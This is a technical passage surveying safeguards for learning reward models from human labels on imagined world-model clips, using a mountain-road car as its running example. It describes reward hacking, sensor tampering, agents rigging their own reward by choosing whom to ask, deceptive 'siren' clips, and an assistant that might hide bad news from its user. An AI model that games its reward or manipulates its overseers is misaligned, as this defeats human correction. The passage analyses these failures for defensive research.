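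The theorem about generative models assumes that the simulator is accurate. A world model trained on one road can generate a drop on the right only by extrapolating, so using such clips to raise coverage makes the argument depend more on their accuracy.

A program that creates coverage may also cover some places poorly. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a quantity called coverability, the lowest C that any distribution of data could achieve. If an agent might go to any of 10,000 places, then however the program distributes its queries, at least one place gets no more than one query in 10,000, and C for a policy that goes there is at least 10,000. Without knowing more about the agent, the program can't do better than spreading its queries evenly, as in the trap example.

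Assuming more about the reward can reduce the coverage needed. If the reward is a weighted sum of three features, the queries only have to vary those features enough to determine the weights, however many states there are. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes this approach. Its algorithm first collects trajectories that cover the space of features and only then asks people to compare them, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several different rewards. It collects them in the real environment, which would be too dangerous for a car on a cliff road, but a world model could in principle supply them. But the guarantee fails if the features leave out something the user cares about.

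Comparisons also have a small advantage, because they need to cover only the difference between the policy the agent might adopt and some reference policy. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the coverage coefficient for comparisons is 0 when the two policies are the same, because there is no difference to learn. If the reference is taken from the recorded data, the learner can be guaranteed to do at least about as well as the recorded behaviour. That would be a useful minimum for a car whose recordings come from careful human drivers.

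### Asking about what the agent would do now

The other way to lower C is to find out where the agent is likely to go. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers can only estimate C, because it depends on the unknown best policy. But the regret formula also involves a second policy, the one the agent would follow under the current reward model, and a program can always compute that.

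ReQueST's search for high predicted reward does roughly this. In the trap example, it would query the trap first, because the trap has the highest predicted reward. The user labels it −10, the program refits the model, and the next search finds the best of the other options.

Suppose a tenth of the queries now go to the trap and a tenth to the honest option. Before the correction, the average error over these queries would be 2 instead of 0.002, so it would be easy to notice. C is 10 for both places. If the correction brings the average error down to 0.01, the regret is at most 2 × 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2. This calculation holds only if the corrected model doesn't lead the agent to a third place. If it does, the search has to continue.

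Reddy and colleagues observed this process in the navigation task. They started the reward model with a few demonstrations, which passed through neutral states in the lower left and reached good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The model extrapolated that states still further up and to the right would be even better. The first searches for high reward therefore produced states in the upper right corner, beyond the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the search settled inside the goal.

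The ReQueST experiments also measured how often the reward model classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, an error that leads to reward hacking. With ReQueST, this rate fell to a low level before any agent acted. The methods that used real clips still produced reward models that extrapolated wrongly.

Another of their tests helps separate the benefit of imagining from the benefit of searching. They let a rival method use the same generative model but choose its queries at random, which in navigation meant picking positions evenly across the map. The digit and navigation models eventually learned from random queries too, though more slowly, while in Car Racing ReQueST's searches did significantly better. Access to unvisited states thus accounts for much of the advantage in the simplest tasks, and searching for queries matters more in the image-based game.

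It is less clear that the benefit comes from the search for high reward. When Reddy and colleagues removed one search at a time, the navigation model got worse without the search for uncertainty but not without the search for high reward. In Car Racing, removing the search for low reward hurt performance most. However, the navigation model was scored on its average accuracy over states spread evenly across the map, and the trap example shows that such an average can hide the one error an agent would exploit.

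Theory gives some support for aiming queries at the agent's current plans. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people compare trajectories from a reference policy with trajectories from the policy that optimises the current reward. Total regret stays within a constant factor of the guarantee for an existing method that picks the most uncertain pair. The proof assumes that the reward is linear, that both policies could still be optimal given the answers so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as comparing the most uncertain pair.

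Pace and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that it is more efficient to ask questions that narrow down which policy could be best than questions that teach the learner the most about the reward in general. For instance, asking how bad it is to drive into a lake may teach the learner a lot about the reward but be irrelevant to a car that would never do it. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, asks people to compare trajectories simulated in a learned world model, and they report that this outperforms asking about recorded ones.

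These searches deal well with overrated behaviour, which is the more dangerous part of the regret. If the reward model doesn't overrate the policy the agent follows, the agent earns at least as much reward as predicted, provided the world model is right. Underrated behaviour is harder to find. A pleasant mountain pass that the reward model mistakenly scores at 0 won't appear among the highest or lowest scores. The car will then keep taking a worse route, which wastes the user's time but doesn't endanger anyone.

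The preview is also reliable only to the extent that it matches the conditions of deployment, but Reddy and colleagues assume that nobody knows in advance where the agent will be used. A car that plans sensibly from every dry starting point may plan quite differently the first time it starts on snow.

### Labels that the agent cannot steer

Another argument for imagined queries concerns who controls the labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the robot's only evidence about the shower's reward is what its sensor reports there, nothing will ever contradict the false reading.

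Everitt and colleagues' remedy is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. They prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get a report on each one from at least one place known to be safe. If it knows of no safe place but knows that at most q places give false reports, it can still do so if it gets reports on each state from more than 2q places. With one bad place, three reports are enough, because the two correct ones form a majority.

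Imagined queries satisfy the first condition about as well as anything could. The user sits in an office and labels the clip of the cliff edge while the car is parked or not yet built. The car can't influence the label by tampering with its own sensors, because it isn't using them.

But the theorem only covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. Everitt and colleagues say that the evaluator's misjudgments probably need a different analysis. A user who doesn't realise that the brakes are overheating will mislabel the descent whether they give the label in the office, in the kitchen or on the mountain. A majority vote among places then returns the same wrong answer, and no place is safe in the theorem's sense.

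Decoupling is also possible for an agent that is already acting. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and receives feedback on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the undeserved approval goes to the other action, so the agent isn't systematically rewarded for the corruption. This gives some of the protection of imagined queries, but the agent still has to take real actions while it learns.

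An agent can also influence its reward by influencing what people tell it, without touching a sensor. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

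A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. An agent that maximises the reward it ends up with will still ask her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking her is the worse action whether the right career is banker or doctor.

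In a small grid world based on the same story, an agent also learned to avoid asking. Its model of the world included the fact that both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. It went straight for the banker's money, expecting a reward of 4.9, but the true reward was −0.1. Fetching the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

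Even if the agent's actions leave the learned reward unchanged on average, the agent can still gain by influencing it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent playing chess should want White or Black to win, and the agent can reverse this before the toss. Each goal has a 50% chance either way, but the agent still makes the reversal because its goal is then to lose its own game, which is much easier than winning.

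Armstrong and colleagues want a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which means that the agent learns its reward from facts that its actions can't alter. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the envelope contains, whereas an agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own.

In ReQueST with a frozen world model, the user finishes labelling before the agent takes its first action, so the agent's actions cannot affect the labels. This protection is weaker in hybrids such as Liu and colleagues' method, where the agent acts between rounds of questions and its experience can affect what the user sees next. It is also weaker when developers update the world model with the agent's own data.

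Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If nobody can change the reward model after deployment, the car has nothing to manipulate, but the user also can't correct the model when the car first encounters snow.

The program that generates the queries also has some influence over the labels. If the user has no settled view, the choice of question can decide the answer, as the child's choice of parent did. In the example of the car whose brakes have failed, a clip filmed from inside the parked van might lead to one label and a clip filmed from the driver's seat to another, and the reward model would learn whichever came first. Nothing in ReQueST's program favours either answer, since it scores each clip separately and ignores how much reward the agent will collect later, but its choice of clip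 can still influence the label by accident. A program trained to ask questions that lead to a reward model under which high reward is easy to get would have the same incentive as the child.

### Clips that look better than they are

A query generator can do harm even if it has no incentive to influence the answer. Some AI safety researchers describe a "siren world", a possible future that looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but conceals something terrible. If such futures are possible, a thorough search for the future that people would rate highest can find one even if nobody designed it. A siren world can put all its resources into appearances, including those a good future would have to use on being good.

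The danger grows with the amount of searching, as it does with errors in the simulator. Someone who picks the best-looking of a few random clips will probably never see a deceptive one, but a program that searches millions may well find one and rank it first.

In ReQueST, this applies mainly to the search for high predicted reward. The reward model learns to predict the user's labels, including the wrong ones. As it improves, the search gets better at finding clips that the user will approve of, including those the user would approve of by mistake. Fitting the labels better therefore doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The searches for uncertainty and novelty don't optimise for approval, so they are less likely to produce clips that look better than they are, though they can still produce confusing ones.

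The natural reply is that the user sees the clip before anyone acts on it. Approving a clip only adds a label to a training set, whereas approving a future in the siren story brings that future about. The user can also replay the clip or come back to it the next day. Reddy and colleagues count reviewing behaviour in advance as a safety benefit, compared with deploying the agent and waiting to see what goes wrong.

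This is a good reply for errors that a person can recognise. A car parked in front of an empty lay-by, or heading for a corner beyond the goal, looks wrong immediately. It is plainly better to catch such errors through imagined queries, where they do no damage, than on the road.

This argument is a weak reply to the siren problem, because a siren clip is by definition one that passes inspection. The user approves it, the reward model becomes more confident in it, and the planner later searches for the same behaviour on the real mountain. The delay between approval and action helps only if something changes the user's mind in the meantime. The decision to stop labelling depends on the same judgment, so a set of clips that all look right may show good driving, or bad driving whose faults this user can't see.

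How far the objection applies depends on how much a clip can conceal. An entire future could hide a great deal of suffering, while a 50-step clip from a racing game can hide very little. No clip in the published tests appears to seduce its viewer, and the penalty on improbable trajectories narrows the search further. Short clips mislead mostly by leaving things out, such as the temperature of the brakes or what happens after the last frame. Longer clips would show more consequences, but they would also give the world model more time to make errors and the search more chances to find a trajectory that looks better than it is.

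The experiments with human labellers described earlier didn't measure whether people make labelling mistakes more often on clips that a search selects for high reward than on random clips of the same length. This comparison would be fairly easy to run in a simulator where the true outcome is known, and it would test the siren objection directly.

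## Safeguards and what each one covers

The simplest protection against worthless labels is to let the user decline to label a clip. ReQueST offers only the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", but someone looking at a strange clip may need to answer "I can't tell" or "this could not happen". A learner should use these two answers differently.

### Letting the user decline

"I can't tell" differs from a tie. When the user calls two clips equally good, training pushes their predicted totals together, which is right only if the user values them equally. The difference matters most when EARS assumes exact answers, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then turn each tie into an equation the reward must satisfy.

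In the lockdown question, the reward function has a penalty of a per unit of illness and b per unit of strictness. Light rules led to 1.536 more units of illness and 168 fewer of strictness than full lockdown. If the user can't decide and presses "equal", the program sets 1.536a = 168b, so a = 109.4b. If the user presses "equal" again when average illness under light rules is 1.1% instead of 1%, the program also sets a = 97.2b. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both equations, so the two answers produce a reward function with no penalty for illness or strictness.

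The learner should therefore leave such a pair out of the training formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with incomparable clips. But it should keep a record of the pair, because the reward model will still assign a score to the foggy view that the user couldn't judge. A program could show the clip again from another angle or let it run longer. It could also train a separate network to predict which situations the user would decline to judge, and make the car slow down or ask for help in those situations.

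The answer "This could not happen" is information about the world model, so developers should remove the clip from the reward data. They can use the answer to correct the simulator, much as *RENEW* uses judgments of realism. But people may reject events that are merely surprising. A driver who has never experienced brake failure may call an accurate clip of it impossible, and deleting that clip would remove a useful example of a real danger. Someone should check rejected clips against recordings or with an expert before deleting them.

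The two labellers in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* each skipped between 29% and 35% of the pairs that both saw, and when one skipped a pair, the other usually did too. This suggests that people who know the task well can recognise many unusable clips.

Letting users skip pairs they can't judge could greatly reduce labelling errors. Suppose a user labels 100 pairs involving danger, guesses on 20 of them and gets half of those wrong, and mislabels only 2% of the rest. About 12 of the 100 labels are wrong, which is between the 10% error rate that the DROPJ car tolerated fairly well and the 15% at which its performance broke down. If the user skips the 20 hard pairs, the error rate falls to 2%. This is only an illustration, because no experiment with imagined clips seems to have compared reward models trained with and without the option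 to decline.

Declining also leaves a set of labels on easier cases, so an accuracy test on them will give too high a score. And it doesn't help when the user is confidently wrong. Someone who watches the smooth descent has no reason to press "I can't tell", even though the brakes are overheated.

### Treating a stated reward as local evidence

Where there are no usable labels, the agent needs some other reason to be careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations they had in mind. The reward function provides little evidence of what they want in other situations.

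In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only these kinds of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about. If it follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through it.

The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a path. Write w̃ for the weights she wrote, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in training. The probability that she would write w̃ if she wanted w is

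P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

The number β represents how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w, given that she wrote w̃.

There was no lava in training, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero. A candidate with a lava weight of −10 therefore explains her choice as well as one with +10, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Its uncertainty about grass shrinks because paths in training crossed grass.

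Computing these probabilities exactly is difficult. The program has to compare w̃ with every other reward function the designer might have written, and it has to solve a separate planning problem to find the behaviour each one produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. One samples a limited number of alternatives. Another treats the robot's behaviour under w̃ as if it were β demonstrations by an expert and infers the reward from those.

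The robot then samples several candidate rewards and chooses the path whose worst score is highest. It can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives lava −10 and ice 0, while another gives lava 0 and ice −10. A path that crosses one square of each scores −10 under either candidate, but −20 if the robot takes the worst score for each square. The step-by-step version worked better in the tests, probably because a single sampled candidate rarely contains the worst case for every terrain.

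Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point for reward. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which path is best under it, but adding a different constant to each candidate can change which path has the best worst case. Giving the average behaviour from training a reward of zero under every candidate worked best here, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to vary between situations.

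The tests used small grid maps, with no lava in training and about 5% lava in the test. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, a simple form of reward hacking. In harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers from its sensors. The method still worked well when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier's output isn't a linear function of the sensor numbers, so the program had to find a linear reward that matched the robot's behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

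The same reasoning applies to labels on imagined clips. If every clip shows a grey road, labels that fit "stay on the road" also fit "stay on grey surfaces", and the agent should remain unsure about a red road. But *Inverse Reward Design* assumes a linear reward and requires repeated planning, so it would be hard to use with a neural network that scores camera images. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) add further questions for the designer, whose answers could resolve some of the uncertainty.

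The method doesn't protect against mistakes about situations the designer considered. If a user has labelled many clips of the steep descent as good, the agent will treat it as good with high confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by the designer to future work. They also note that the robot will avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with the bad ones.

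### Staying pessimistic about the simulator

Sim-OPRL, the algorithm by Pace and colleagues, queries the user about imagined behaviour. It selects useful queries by looking for uncertainty about what the user wants, but avoids behaviour where it is uncertain about how the world would respond.

The program trains several world models on different samples of the same recordings. For every state and action, it finds the largest difference between any two models' predictions and multiplies it by the highest possible reward. This gives u_T, the uncertainty about what will happen. The program also trains several reward models on the user's comparisons, and the largest difference between their predictions gives u_R, the uncertainty about how good the outcome would be.

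To make a query, the program finds the best policy for each reward model in turn, after subtracting a penalty for u_T. It simulates these policies and shows the user the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most about which is better. The user therefore compares plans that might turn out to be best, in places where the world models mostly agree. After the last comparison, the program looks for the policy with the highest total of

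R̂ − λ_R u_R − λ_T u_T,

where R̂ is the average predicted reward and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. If the uncertainties are at least as large as the actual errors, this total is a lower bound on what the policy will earn.

Suppose a delivery car can take a familiar road or an unrecorded shortcut, with these invented totals:

| | Familiar road | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, R̂ | 8 | 12 |
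| Uncertainty about the reward, u_R | 0.5 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about what will happen, u_T | 0.2 | 5 |
| Lower bound with both λs at 1 | 7.3 | 5 |

A planner that uses only the predicted reward takes the shortcut, while one that uses the lower bound takes the familiar road. If the prediction was right, the cautious planner gets 4 fewer points per delivery. More labels alone won't change its decision, because even if they reduce u_R for the shortcut to 0.2, the shortcut's lower bound rises only to 6.8. Someone has to record what the shortcut is like. If the recordings then reduce u_T to 1, the lower bound becomes 10.8 and the car switches to the shortcut.

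The protection fails if the world models all make the same false prediction. Suppose a bridge on the shortcut has collapsed, but every model predicts that it is intact, so u_T is 0.1. The lower bound is then 9.9, and the car takes the shortcut. The penalty also can't help the car choose when everything is unfamiliar. If snow adds 5 to u_T on both roads, both lower bounds fall by 5 and the car's choice doesn't change. The car needs an additional rule, such as stopping when even the best lower bound is too low.

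In the theory, simulating plans removes one of the two coverage terms from the bound on regret. The labels no longer depend on how well recorded trajectories cover the best policy, because the program generates the trajectories it needs. The recordings still have to cover that policy well enough to train the world model. A less accurate world model also increases the number of comparisons needed, which grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the regret the user will accept and ε_T is the part due to the world model. If the user accepts 20 points of regret, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons.

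Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons that each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated task | Recorded trajectories, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Trajectories from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped decision problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
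| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In all five tasks, Sim-OPRL needed fewer comparisons than the method that collected labels on recordings. On sepsis treatment, however, it needed three times as many as a method that could act in the environment and improve its world model along the way. Avoiding interaction can therefore increase the number of labels needed as well as reduce accuracy.

In the star-shaped problem, performance dropped when the researchers removed pessimism from the final policy, and also when they removed it only from the queries. But this problem suits a cautious method because it contains a state that the data doesn't show how to reach. ReQueST similarly penalises improbable clips, but it can still search for disasters. Sim-OPRL mostly leaves out the unfamiliar accidents that motivated hypothetical queries, so it learns less about them and relies on avoiding them.

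### Several reward models instead of one

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models. ReQueST uses disagreement between the networks in an ensemble to choose questions. The finished agent can also be protected by having it avoid behaviour on which the networks disagree.

An agent can combine the networks' scores in several ways. Suppose five networks give an icy shortcut scores of 9, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and all give a gritted road 2.5. The shortcut's average is 3, so an agent that uses averages takes it because of one excessive score. An agent that uses the lowest score compares 1 with 2.5 and takes the gritted road. An agent that subtracts half the variance from the average also takes the road, because the shortcut's variance of 9.2 lowers its score to −1.6. If all five networks give the shortcut a 9, the agent takes it under any of these methods.

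Most tests of this protection use language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones on its preferences. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one the small models scored highest. With the reversed labels, ensembles improved the final result by about 75% over single reward models. The researchers saw no sign of reward hacking when they ranked each answer by its lowest score from any model in the ensemble or used the variance penalty, but they still saw it with the plain average. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, they also needed a small penalty for straying from its original behaviour.

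However, those planted errors were random, and ensembles handle random errors best. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, where they trained reward models on human preferences. They varied the random seed either from pretraining, when the networks learned from general text, or only in the last stage of training, on the preferences. On a summarising task, the best-scoring answers beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in the last stage, and 90% with one that differed from pretraining onwards.

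Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating anything false. All the networks in an ensemble rewarded these changes, so their scores differed too little to give much warning.

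Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how networks extrapolate. Ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training matter. Far from the training data, all the networks may extend the same pattern, as in the earlier example of two networks trained on data without snow.

### Why more networks don't reveal a shared mistake

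Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit mathematically. If J networks make errors of similar size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent networks would. With ρ = 0.5, five networks are worth 1.7 independent ones and 100 are worth 1.98. However many networks developers add, the result never exceeds 2.

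Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between networks. If every network scores the descent with overheated brakes at 5, the true value could be 5, or it could be −10, with every network wrong by 15. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers can't tell the cases apart from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers also need outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

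Outside evidence can be wrong too. If developers compare the networks with one imperfect judge, an error by the judge looks like an error that all the networks share. Using two judges can solve this if their mistakes are unrelated, because then only the networks' own errors show up consistently against both. Afrin and Shihab suggest using different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a separate judge, instead of two similar language models. For a car, developers might use the measured outcome of a drive and a passenger's rating.

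Experiments with several evaluators fit this theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on rewards from a group of evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

World-model ensembles have a similar problem, which matters for Sim-OPRL's penalty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a robotic world model whose five ensemble members are separate output layers on one shared network. Their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty that the shared network doesn't represent. Five fully separate models improved the ratio between actual error and disagreement by a factor of 2.0, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters. The comparison at equal capacity was too small to show whether the separation itself caused the improvement.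 Disagreement also can't measure errors that arise because no network of this design could represent the real dynamics.

### Detecting situations unlike the training data

Another safeguard measures unfamiliarity directly instead of relying on disagreement between networks. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the training data, and the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's reward. This reverses the approach of curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which use the same kind of prediction error to send agents towards new experiences.

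On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the reward model alone to choose the best of 512 answers to each problem gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. Adding a penalty based on predicting the reward model's own features raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1%. Predicting the features of a random network instead, as an established curiosity method does, helped much less.

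The penalty was less effective on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems unlike those used to train the small network. Accuracy still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of candidates grew, compared with a fall to 1.7% without the penalty. Choosing the most typical answer without the reward model gave 22.1%, so the reward model's scores made the choice worse on this set. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty, based on how far a response's features lie from their usual distribution.

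A detector of this kind could warn a car about snow even if five reward models all gave it the same high score. But the hypothetical queries could also mislead the detector. If developers train it on every labelled clip, a clip of loose gravel makes gravel count as familiar even if the user labelled the clip wrongly. The detector then doesn't penalise gravel, although the reward model has learned from the wrong label. Developers could instead train the detector only on real recordings, but it would then penalise every situation that appears only in the imagined clips, including those the user labelled correctly.

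### Checking against reality

Some checks need no new driving. Developers can hold back part of the recordings from training, then give the world model the same starting situations and actions and compare the imagined clips with what happened. They can also show a user the real and imagined versions in random order. If the user labels both the same way, the world model's errors probably don't matter for that label. Both checks work only for recorded situations, so they can't show whether the world model correctly predicts what happens when someone drives off a cliff if nobody did so in the recordings.

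Real trajectories can also test the finished reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 for this. Their method collected no trajectories to learn its reward, but the test trajectories came from agents training with access to the true reward. A road project would have to find safe recordings or drive the routes, including bad ones. It would also need trusted judgments of which drives were better, because the true reward isn't available outside a simulator.

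Repeating questions needs no interaction and adds only labelling time. Suppose that a clip is either safe or unsafe and each answer has an independent chance e of being wrong. Two answers to the same clip will then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18% of repeated clips get different answers, e is about 10%. Changing a question's wording or the order of the clips can also reveal preferences that the user makes up on the spot. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward in proportion to uncertainty about people's preferences and uncertainty in the model. But if a user wrongly calls the overheated descent safe every time the question is repeated, the estimate of e will be zero.

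To check clips of unrecorded events, someone has to make the events happen. The Gemini robotics team did this safely for a few hazards by rebuilding the scenes with props. On a mountain road, a foam barrier could replace a rock wall, though a slide on ice would be harder to stage safely. Such tests reintroduce a limited amount of interaction, and it takes many of them to rule out rare errors. If 300 randomly chosen clips all match reality, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of clips are wrong. To be as confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are wrong, they need about 30,000 clips without an error. They also have to draw the sample from the clips that the search produces, because ordinary clips contain fewer errors.

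Staged deployment restores the most real interaction. The car might begin at walking speed on a closed track with a safety driver, then move to quiet roads and finally to the pass. After each stage, users label real clips, together with what happened later, and developers refit both models. This can catch mistakes that every other check misses. For example, if the brakes overheat on a gentle test slope, the user learns that the imagined clip left out brake heating.

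Each stage of a staged deployment gives up part of the original aim, which was to learn about danger without causing it. The early stages may also be too gentle to reveal what goes wrong on the pass. Relabelling while the agent acts gives it a chance to influence its own reward, so it would be safer to update the reward model only between stages. Caution at the start may not carry over to later stages. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can show more reward hacking when they later adapt online. Nobody seems to have tested staged deployment to correct labels on imagined behaviour, so the argument for it rests mainly on evidence from other settings, such as the Pong agents that did badly when labelling stopped early.

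### Help for the labeller

Longer clips show more consequences but are harder to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling for behaviour that a user can't evaluate alone. Developers first use reward models to train assistants on narrow tasks that people can judge. The user then judges a harder task with help from those assistants, and an agent trained on that task can help the user judge an even harder one.

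For the mountain road, one assistant might estimate the brakes' temperature from the speed, slope and braking, and another might search an hour's drive for near misses. An engineer can check both assistants on short drives with known outcomes. When the user watches the smooth descent, the first assistant reports that the brakes have reached a dangerous temperature, and the user labels the clip unsafe. Assistants can supply facts the user is missing, which declining to answer and repeating questions cannot do.

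The assistant can report only what it can infer. If no recording includes brake temperature and no physical model supplies it, the assistant has no better basis for a warning than the user does. Errors can also pass from one level to the next. If each of three levels is right 95% of the time and any error makes the final judgment wrong, that judgment is right about 86% of the time. Assistants trained on the same data may share their errors, which makes their agreement poor evidence that they are right. An assistant also chooses what to tell the user, so one rewarded for the user's approval might learn to leave out bad news.

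None of the tests of imagined behaviour described so far used recursive reward modelling. Labellers had simpler aids, such as replaying a clip frame by frame or comparing pairs that differed in only two features. These aids make labelling easier but don't supply facts missing from the clip. No one has yet tested whether an assistant could reliably supply those facts for long imagined trajectories.

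| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | New real-world interaction | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell" | Guesses on unreadable or undecided cases | None | Confident mistakes; cases left without labels |
| "This could not happen" | Visibly false clips | None | Plausible errors; real events that look impossible |
| Inverse reward design | Rewards applied beyond the situations they were meant for | None | Mistakes about situations the designer considered; missed opportunities |
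| Sim-OPRL's pessimism | Plans that rely on uncertain predictions | None after the recordings | False predictions shared by all world models; situations where every option is unfamiliar |
| Reward-model ensembles | Errors that differ between networks | None | Errors that all networks share |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Extrapolation far from the training data | None | Wrong labels on familiar cases |
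| Held-out recordings | Errors in recorded situations | None if the recordings already exist | Events nobody recorded |
| Repeated labels | Inconsistent answers | None | Mistakes the user always repeats |
| Staging imagined events | False clips of unrecorded events | Limited, with props where possible | Rare errors; events too dangerous to stage |
| Staged deployment with relabelling | Missing facts and new conditions | The most, increasing with each stage | Dangers absent from the early stages; harm during testing |
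| Recursive reward modelling | Behaviour too long or complex to judge alone | None if the assistants learn from existing data | Facts missing from that data; errors the assistants share |
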